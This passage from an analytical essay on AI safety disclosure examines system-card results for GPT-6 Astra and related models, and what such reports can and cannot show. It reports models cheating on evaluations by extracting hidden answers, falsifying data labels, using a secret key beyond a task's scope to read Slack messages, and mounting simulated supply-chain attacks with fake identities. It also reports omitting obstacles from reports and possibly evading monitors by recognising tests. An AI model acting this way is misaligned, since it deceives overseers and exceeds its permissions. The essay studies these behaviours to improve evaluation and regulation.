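|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
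| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Three of the four scores exceed their thresholds when refusals count as correct, so OpenAI takes the precaution of treating Astra as High. The thresholds are debatable because a model might score below most experts and still help a novice a great deal, or score well and be of little use in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

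A reader can find out what nobody tested by listing the harms that worry her and looking for a test of each. After the attack on Hugging Face, her list would include agents that coordinate without permission. OpenAI tested whether Astra sought out or obeyed unfamiliar agents. But it writes that these tests did not cover communication between agents working for the same user in Codex, its programming tool, although it had noticed this behaviour in internal testing.

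### Results depend on how testers score them

Astra's score for tacit laboratory knowledge, the kind people learn by doing, is below or above the threshold depending on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra refused or didn't fully answer 16 of the test's 60 questions. It scores 63.33 per cent (38 correct answers) if those 16 aren't counted as correct and 90 per cent (54) if they are. Counting them as correct is cautious, because a model may be able to answer questions it refuses, but doing so may also overstate the model's knowledge.

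OpenAI could resolve that doubt by giving the same test to a version that doesn't refuse. Cheating is harder to deal with. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. In some, the model exploited bugs in the test or broke the task's rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

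| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester discards those four attempts. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for a skill the task is not meant to measure. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it had no data left for several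 of its most informative long tasks.

METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Other testers face the same difficulty, since AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. With full disclosure, readers can see how much the scoring rule matters but not which rule is right.

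### What a clean result leaves possible

Suppose a model passes 300 safety tests without a failure. If it fails at a rate *p* each time, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

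Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a set of tests finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of tests, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests with no failures, the rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures.

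Apollo's work on Astra shows how easily a small test can miss a rare failure. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. When the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate in that situation could still be as high as 150 in a million.

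The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Running ten scenarios 30 times each produces 300 results but tests only ten situations, and an attacker will search for the situations that cause failures. OpenAI came closer to ordinary use with a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex. It replaced the last turn of each conversation with a new one generated by Astra. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged response, Astra was asked only to investigate duplicate notifications but extracted a secret key and used it to read Slack messages. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such flags.

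Establishing a dangerous ability takes far fewer tests. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test how well models can hack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The same calculation, without the approximation for small *p*, shows that the model's true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent. Such a network would still be at risk at that rate, because an attacker who fails can try again.

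### When models recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 2 per cent of test runs before further training and 20.6 per cent after it. They also edited the reasoning to add or remove such remarks and found that the model took fewer covert actions when the remarks were present, so its good behaviour in tests was partly a response to being tested.

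More recent models often mention evaluations. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. These tests differ from those of 2025, so the numbers don't form a single trend. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

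Realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. In OpenAI's simulation of staff tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence, but the exclusion can't catch cases where a model recognised a test without writing that down. The monitor also relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some of its misbehaviour.

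METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported the misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported much less misbehaviour from Astra. That may well be a real improvement, but the published results can't rule out that Astra learned to avoid detection.

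Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that correctly identifies its targets as simulated might attack them but leave real ones alone. So readers can't assume that every real failure rate is higher than the published one.

### What the developer doesn't know

An honest company can report only the failures it has thought to look for. OpenAI developed one of its main alignment tests because the Hugging Face attack had revealed a kind of behaviour worth testing. AISI regards finding failures that no earlier model has shown as "an urgent and open technical question", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

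Models have also surprised AISI, which has no product to sell. During a routine cyber evaluation this year, AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. AISI also spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two models released that year did.

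The tests are also unfinished. OpenAI is considering dropping two of its four tests for the High biological threshold because models may already score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. It calls the threshold for one of its Critical-level tests preliminary and expects to change its methods as it learns more. A law can require a company to disclose such doubts, but only more research can resolve them, which is one reason for governments to fund work on evaluation.

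### A company claim beside an independent test

In the card's summary, OpenAI writes that Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". Part of its evidence is a honeypot, or planted temptation. OpenAI took very hard problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of cases, while Astra never did.

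AISI tested the same quality by simulating difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. It wanted to see whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The simulation involved no real systems. Both OpenAI and AISI ran their tests without the safeguards meant to block cyberattacks.

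| | OpenAI's honeypot: substantial attack | AISI's simulation: completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not compared here | 0% |

The two tests rank Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, and both results can be correct. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill, so the weaker models may sometimes have tried and failed, but this can't fully explain the difference because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often. OpenAI's training penalised cheating on other tasks, which may have taught Astra to leave a planted shortcut alone without making it cautious about a long, indirect route. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

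OpenAI reports in the card that Astra attacked in 60 of AISI's 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 60 runs come to 12 per cent, well below the 29.2 per cent AISI published later, probably because the two figures cover different runs or were counted differently. Astra often asked for permission, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

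The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's. Astra was better than its predecessor at leaving planted shortcuts alone and accepting explicit refusals, but worse in AISI's test at inferring limits that nobody had clearly stated. A company that uses it should specify what is off limits and make sure a person answers its requests for permission. OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's findings in its card. But the seven-point summary at the front doesn't mention them, and the section that does gives no figure for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers couldn't tell from that section that Astra had done worse.

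Independent test results match OpenAI's account more closely on what Astra can do. OpenAI rated Astra Critical partly because it had broken out of a web browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard hacking challenges against real software and hardware, though neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

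On 1 December, AISI reported that Astra had broken into Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network had no planted route for an attacker, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team was defending it, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The test supports OpenAI's claim that Astra can attack well-protected systems on its own, but does not show that it would get past an alert security team.

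### Gaps that better rules could close

Some gaps exist because a company chose what to publish. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, didn't cover the Pro version. Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is true. Suppose a model is dangerous and a company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of missing the danger. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one test will miss it, and the company could publish only that result. Legislators could require developers to list every test they ran for each severe risk, including any they abandoned, much as registers of drug trials include those that journals never published.

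Missing details about test methods are just as easy to fix. "No failures" could describe ten runs or 20,000, and a reader needs the number to estimate the highest plausible failure rate with the rule of three. A reporting form could require the number of runs and distinct scenarios, the model version, the safeguards, the time allowed and the scoring rule. If testers changed the scoring rule after seeing the results, the form should show the score under both the old and new rules.

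Late publication leaves readers without facts when they most need them. OpenAI expanded its warnings about the alignment tests six days after it began releasing Astra. AISI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol appeared 25 days after the release. By then, customers could already have given Astra access to their systems. If outside tests are still under way on release day, the developer could at least list them and say when it expects the results.

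### What readers can learn with confidence

A published safety framework is reliable evidence of what a company has promised, even when the company's test results are uncertain. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published the safeguards it intended to apply. Reports also describe processes that an auditor could check against dated records. For example, OpenAI writes that Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and that the company paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards.

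A company's admissions about its product usually deserve more weight than its praise, because it has little reason to invent them. thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work. Customers can respond by checking the work itself. The label "Critical" is more ambiguous, because OpenAI must add expensive safeguards when it applies the label, but the label is also advertising for how powerful the model is.

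Readers can often find contradictions within a single document, as with Astra's summary and the section on AISI's test. Changes are easiest to see by saving each version and comparing it with the next. The Astra card includes a dated log of its main revisions and describes a change in how OpenAI measures the most severe biological risk. OpenAI is retiring two of its three older tests for the Critical level and adding three new ones. It published results for the retired tests one last time, so readers can still compare Astra with earlier models on them.

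## Judging whether disclosure changes what companies do

Disclosure makes a model safer only if the company publishes a fact that matters, someone understands it, that person can respond in a way the company cares about, and the company then changes its conduct and not just its wording. Finding a contradiction in a system card doesn't make the model safer by itself. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil described a similar sequence in *Full Disclosure* (2007), their study of disclosure rules in other fields.

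Customers can respond to a disclosure without the company changing what it does. A bank that reads about a weakness in Astra can guard against it in its own systems, but OpenAI has little reason to change the model unless many customers complain or leave.

### Who could act on a safety report

Companies that buy access to a model can switch developers, but they have little reason to pay extra for better biological safeguards. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects her own health, whereas these companies bear almost none of the harm if a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen. They care about leaked data and unauthorised purchases, so they are more likely to press developers on those.

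Investors lose money when a court or regulator punishes a developer, but also when a safety test delays a release. Insurers have a better reason to read safety reports, because they would pay the claims. But they can also refuse to cover the risk, and then they don't need to measure it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some corporate policies.

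Employees understand the reports best and are expensive to replace. Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives a rare account of how publication affects them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He believes the policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak because it gave busy teams a shared public goal. In 2025, the company published a report on its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. When colleagues later considered changing one of those safeguards, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

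According to that account, the prospect of publication influenced decisions before any outsider had read anything. The account comes from one employee with a stake in the policy's reputation, so it can't establish how large the effect was.

Legislators can change the rules for every company at once, but they act slowly. Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy and similar ones helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU. If so, voluntary disclosure led to legislation, though mostly to laws requiring more disclosure. Karnofsky thinks governments have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that, without audits, California's officials depend largely on press reports and whistleblowers to notice broken promises.

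### Why silence doesn't expose the worst developers

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose their quality even if no law requires it, through a process called unravelling. Suppose four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and buyers know the four scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each developer has the average score, 60, so the developer with 90 does better by publishing. The average among the silent developers then falls to 50, so the one with 70 publishes too. The average falls again to 40, so the one with 50 also publishes. Buyers can then work out that the only silent developer has the lowest score.

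The argument that companies will disclose results voluntarily depends on buyers being able to verify a score without effort or expense, but checking a frontier model's score takes access, expertise and weeks of work. Buyers must also know that the company has a score to hide. An AI developer's silence could mean that it got a bad result or that it never ran the test, and a company can avoid a bad result by not testing. Everyone also has to agree on which results are good. A low score on a biology test might mean that the model is harmless or that the testers made little effort.

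People may also fail to assume the worst when information is withheld, as the theory requires. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin let some participants choose whether to reveal a number to others, who then guessed it. When the number stayed hidden, the others guessed too high on average, so participants with low numbers benefited from hiding them.

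The behaviour of AI companies looks like incomplete unravelling. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index attributes this to companies wanting to avoid a low score but gaining little from a high one. Unravelling theory predicts that each company would have kept publishing to distinguish itself from the one below.

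### Restaurants, drinking water and heart surgery

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure in other fields for decades. The best-known success is Los Angeles County's restaurant grading. In January 1998 the county began issuing a letter grade after each hygiene inspection, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display the grade in the window.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie estimated that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than they would have with a B. Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent. Cities that left display voluntary did almost as well as those that required it. This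 fits the theory of unravelling, since an official inspector had already verified the grade, though restaurants may also have expected display to become compulsory.

The illness estimate came from comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California. In 1998 hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent elsewhere in the state, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. A fuller statistical model produced the 20 per cent estimate. Either figure measures the effect of the cards only if admissions in the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend.

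Salmonella would probably have fallen in Los Angeles even without restaurant grading, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Using records from 1983 to 2009, they found that Southern California had been recovering from one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by a single egg ranch. In 1998, reported salmonella rates fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When they applied the original study's method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent benefit.

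In their reply to Ho and colleagues, which shares the main title *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their result but reported that the decline in illness was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The illness finding is therefore weak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue. But higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner, and the Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient.

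By the time of the challenge, nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators had cited the illness finding in support of grading in 61 per cent of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

The evidence that diners respond to grades is better, and it suggests that presentation matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on a collaboration with the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores to people choosing a restaurant in San Francisco. Purchase intentions for low scorers fell by 12 per cent relative to other restaurants. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. A safety report of several hundred pages is very different from a warning at the point of sale, but a government department could provide something closer to one by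 attaching a one-page summary of test results to every contract for an AI model.

Drinking water may be a better guide to AI, because households can rarely switch supplier. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Large utilities had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. In a 2008 paper, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the rule cut total violations at the large utilities by 30 to 44 per cent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Lost sales can't explain much of that, so embarrassment or political pressure probably does. Those pressures could also work on an AI developer whose models put at risk people who never chose to use them.

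Some of the reported improvement in water quality may not have been real. In 2009 Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead reported evidence that some Massachusetts utilities took extra samples after a bad result. One rule limited the percentage of samples that could contain certain bacteria, so additional clean samples could bring a utility back under the limit. An AI developer can similarly offset a bad result by running a safety test several times and reporting the average.

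In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that gave the death rates of coronary bypass patients for each hospital and surgeon. In a 2003 study, David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly patients in those states with patients elsewhere. They found that the report cards led to bypasses being given to healthier patients, by roughly 4 to 5 per cent as measured by hospital spending in the year before surgery. This suggests that surgeons and hospitals were avoiding sicker patients who might raise their published death rates. Sicker heart patients had worse outcomes overall, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

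An AI company that suffers when its model fails a test has a reason to choose an easier test, just as surgeons had a reason to choose easier patients. New York adjusted surgeons' death rates for how ill their patients were, but surgeons could still see risks that the adjustment missed. AI developers have more room for this kind of selection than surgeons had, because they usually design the test, run it and set the passing score.

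Effect sizes from studies of disclosure in restaurants, drinking water and hospitals can't be applied to frontier AI. Those fields had outcomes to count, such as violations and deaths. Counting catastrophes won't show whether a frontier AI disclosure law works, because a law that prevented one would look the same for years as a law that did nothing. Researchers have to study earlier steps instead, such as whether companies test for longer, delay risky releases or strengthen safeguards.

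### What the AI indices can show

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has now appeared three times, and its average score rose sharply before falling again.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Some companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the rest |

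Changes in how the index was compiled help explain why scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, so the scores don't show that companies became much more open and then withdrew. In 2024, companies could disclose new information in the reports they prepared for the index. The 2025 edition added questions on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into responding. Following a single company over time can be more informative. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, despite the additional questions.

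The 2025 edition came out in December, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it could serve as a baseline. Measuring a change would require asking the same companies the same questions for a later edition.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as disclosure. The institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade companies on 37 indicators. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 in the July 2026 edition, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). In the December 2025 edition, they scored 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, a change too small to be meaningful.

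The leaders' scores barely moved during the first six months of California's SB 53. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. It is hard to attribute both changes to the law. Mistral also failed, although it is based in the EU and has signed the EU's code of practice.

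Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can improve its overall grade by publishing more without making its models any safer. The subject grades are more informative. The best grade for information sharing was a B+, while the best for "existential safety", which covers plans to keep control of extremely capable systems, was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. If the reviewers are right, some companies are fairly open about inadequate plans. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) describes similarly poor grades in the previous edition.

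No published study appears to compare companies' safety frameworks before and after SB 53 took effect. The number of frameworks is weak evidence of the law's effect, because most of the growth came before the law applied. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, over half of them during 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also counted 12 in early 2026.

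A useful comparison would look at what the frameworks contain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several ways they differ, including how often companies test, how much margin they leave below a dangerous threshold, and whether they promise to pause or even to delete a model's weights. A researcher could record these details for each company in September 2025 and again a year later, with developers outside California's reach as a comparison group. But there are about a dozen companies, and many are also subject to the EU's rules, so the researcher would struggle to isolate the effect of SB 53.

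She would also have to check whether companies followed what they wrote. The November 2025 update cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. One plausible reason is that outsiders can look for a watermark but can't inspect a company's internal security.

### Whether legal duties make companies promise less

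Because SB 53 fines companies that break their published frameworks, company lawyers have a reason to remove ambitious promises as well as precise ones. Critics who think this is happening can point to Anthropic, which dropped its best-known safety pledge on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

| Subject | Anthropic's earlier policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
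| Pausing | Pause development and deployment if the required safeguards aren't ready | No pledge to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A company commitment once models become capable enough | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular schedule | Every three to six months |

The earlier pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protection. The company has moved from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them to weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

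Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the pause pledge, but it gives three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but it can't show that it is high. Second, the political climate has turned against regulation. Third, no single company can put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone, including a level of security against state hackers that the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

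Karnofsky adds a reason similar to the problem with surgeons' report cards. Admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he expects it to assess risks more honestly now that an unwelcome answer has less serious consequences. The counterargument is that a safety policy is supposed to attach serious consequences to some answers. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that people had made career decisions because they believed the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples.

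The timing makes it unlikely that SB 53 prompted the revision. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025. The bill gained its disclosure duties only that July, and IAPP's *The new frontier* dates its adoption to 29 September. OpenAI had already loosened its own framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither Karnofsky nor Anthropic gives legal liability as a reason. SB 53's small fines would also matter much less to a company than a pause in training.

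Anthropic had limited its legal exposure before it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the company published its plan for meeting the California law, SB 53, on 19 December 2025. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, was separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic's announcement described as voluntary. If courts accept that separation, breaking the pause pledge would not have violated the duty to follow a published framework. The pledge would still have carried some legal risk, because SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

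The evidence can't show that the law caused the change, but it doesn't rule out that the law played a smaller part. Lawyers may have influenced the final wording in the months after the bill passed, and companies have little reason to publish legal advice. Internal drafts from before and after September 2025 would be the best evidence.

SB 53 may have preserved some of Anthropic's commitments. Williams and Freund note that the company's revised voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. Its compliance framework, as Anthropic described it in December, covers all of these, and SB 53 includes them in its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that has both a legally required framework and a voluntary policy may therefore promise less in the voluntary policy while the law preserves the commitments in the required framework.

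Anthropic predicted in December 2025 that SB 53 would prevent companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly". Anthropic did abandon its own pledge publicly and explained why at length, but the law didn't require it to. SB 53 requires a justification only for changes to the safety framework it makes companies publish. Legislators could extend that duty to any safety commitment a large developer has published. Some companies might respond by publishing fewer commitments. But reviewers for the July 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and requiring explanations would at least show whether each company blamed its rivals, its tests or the law.
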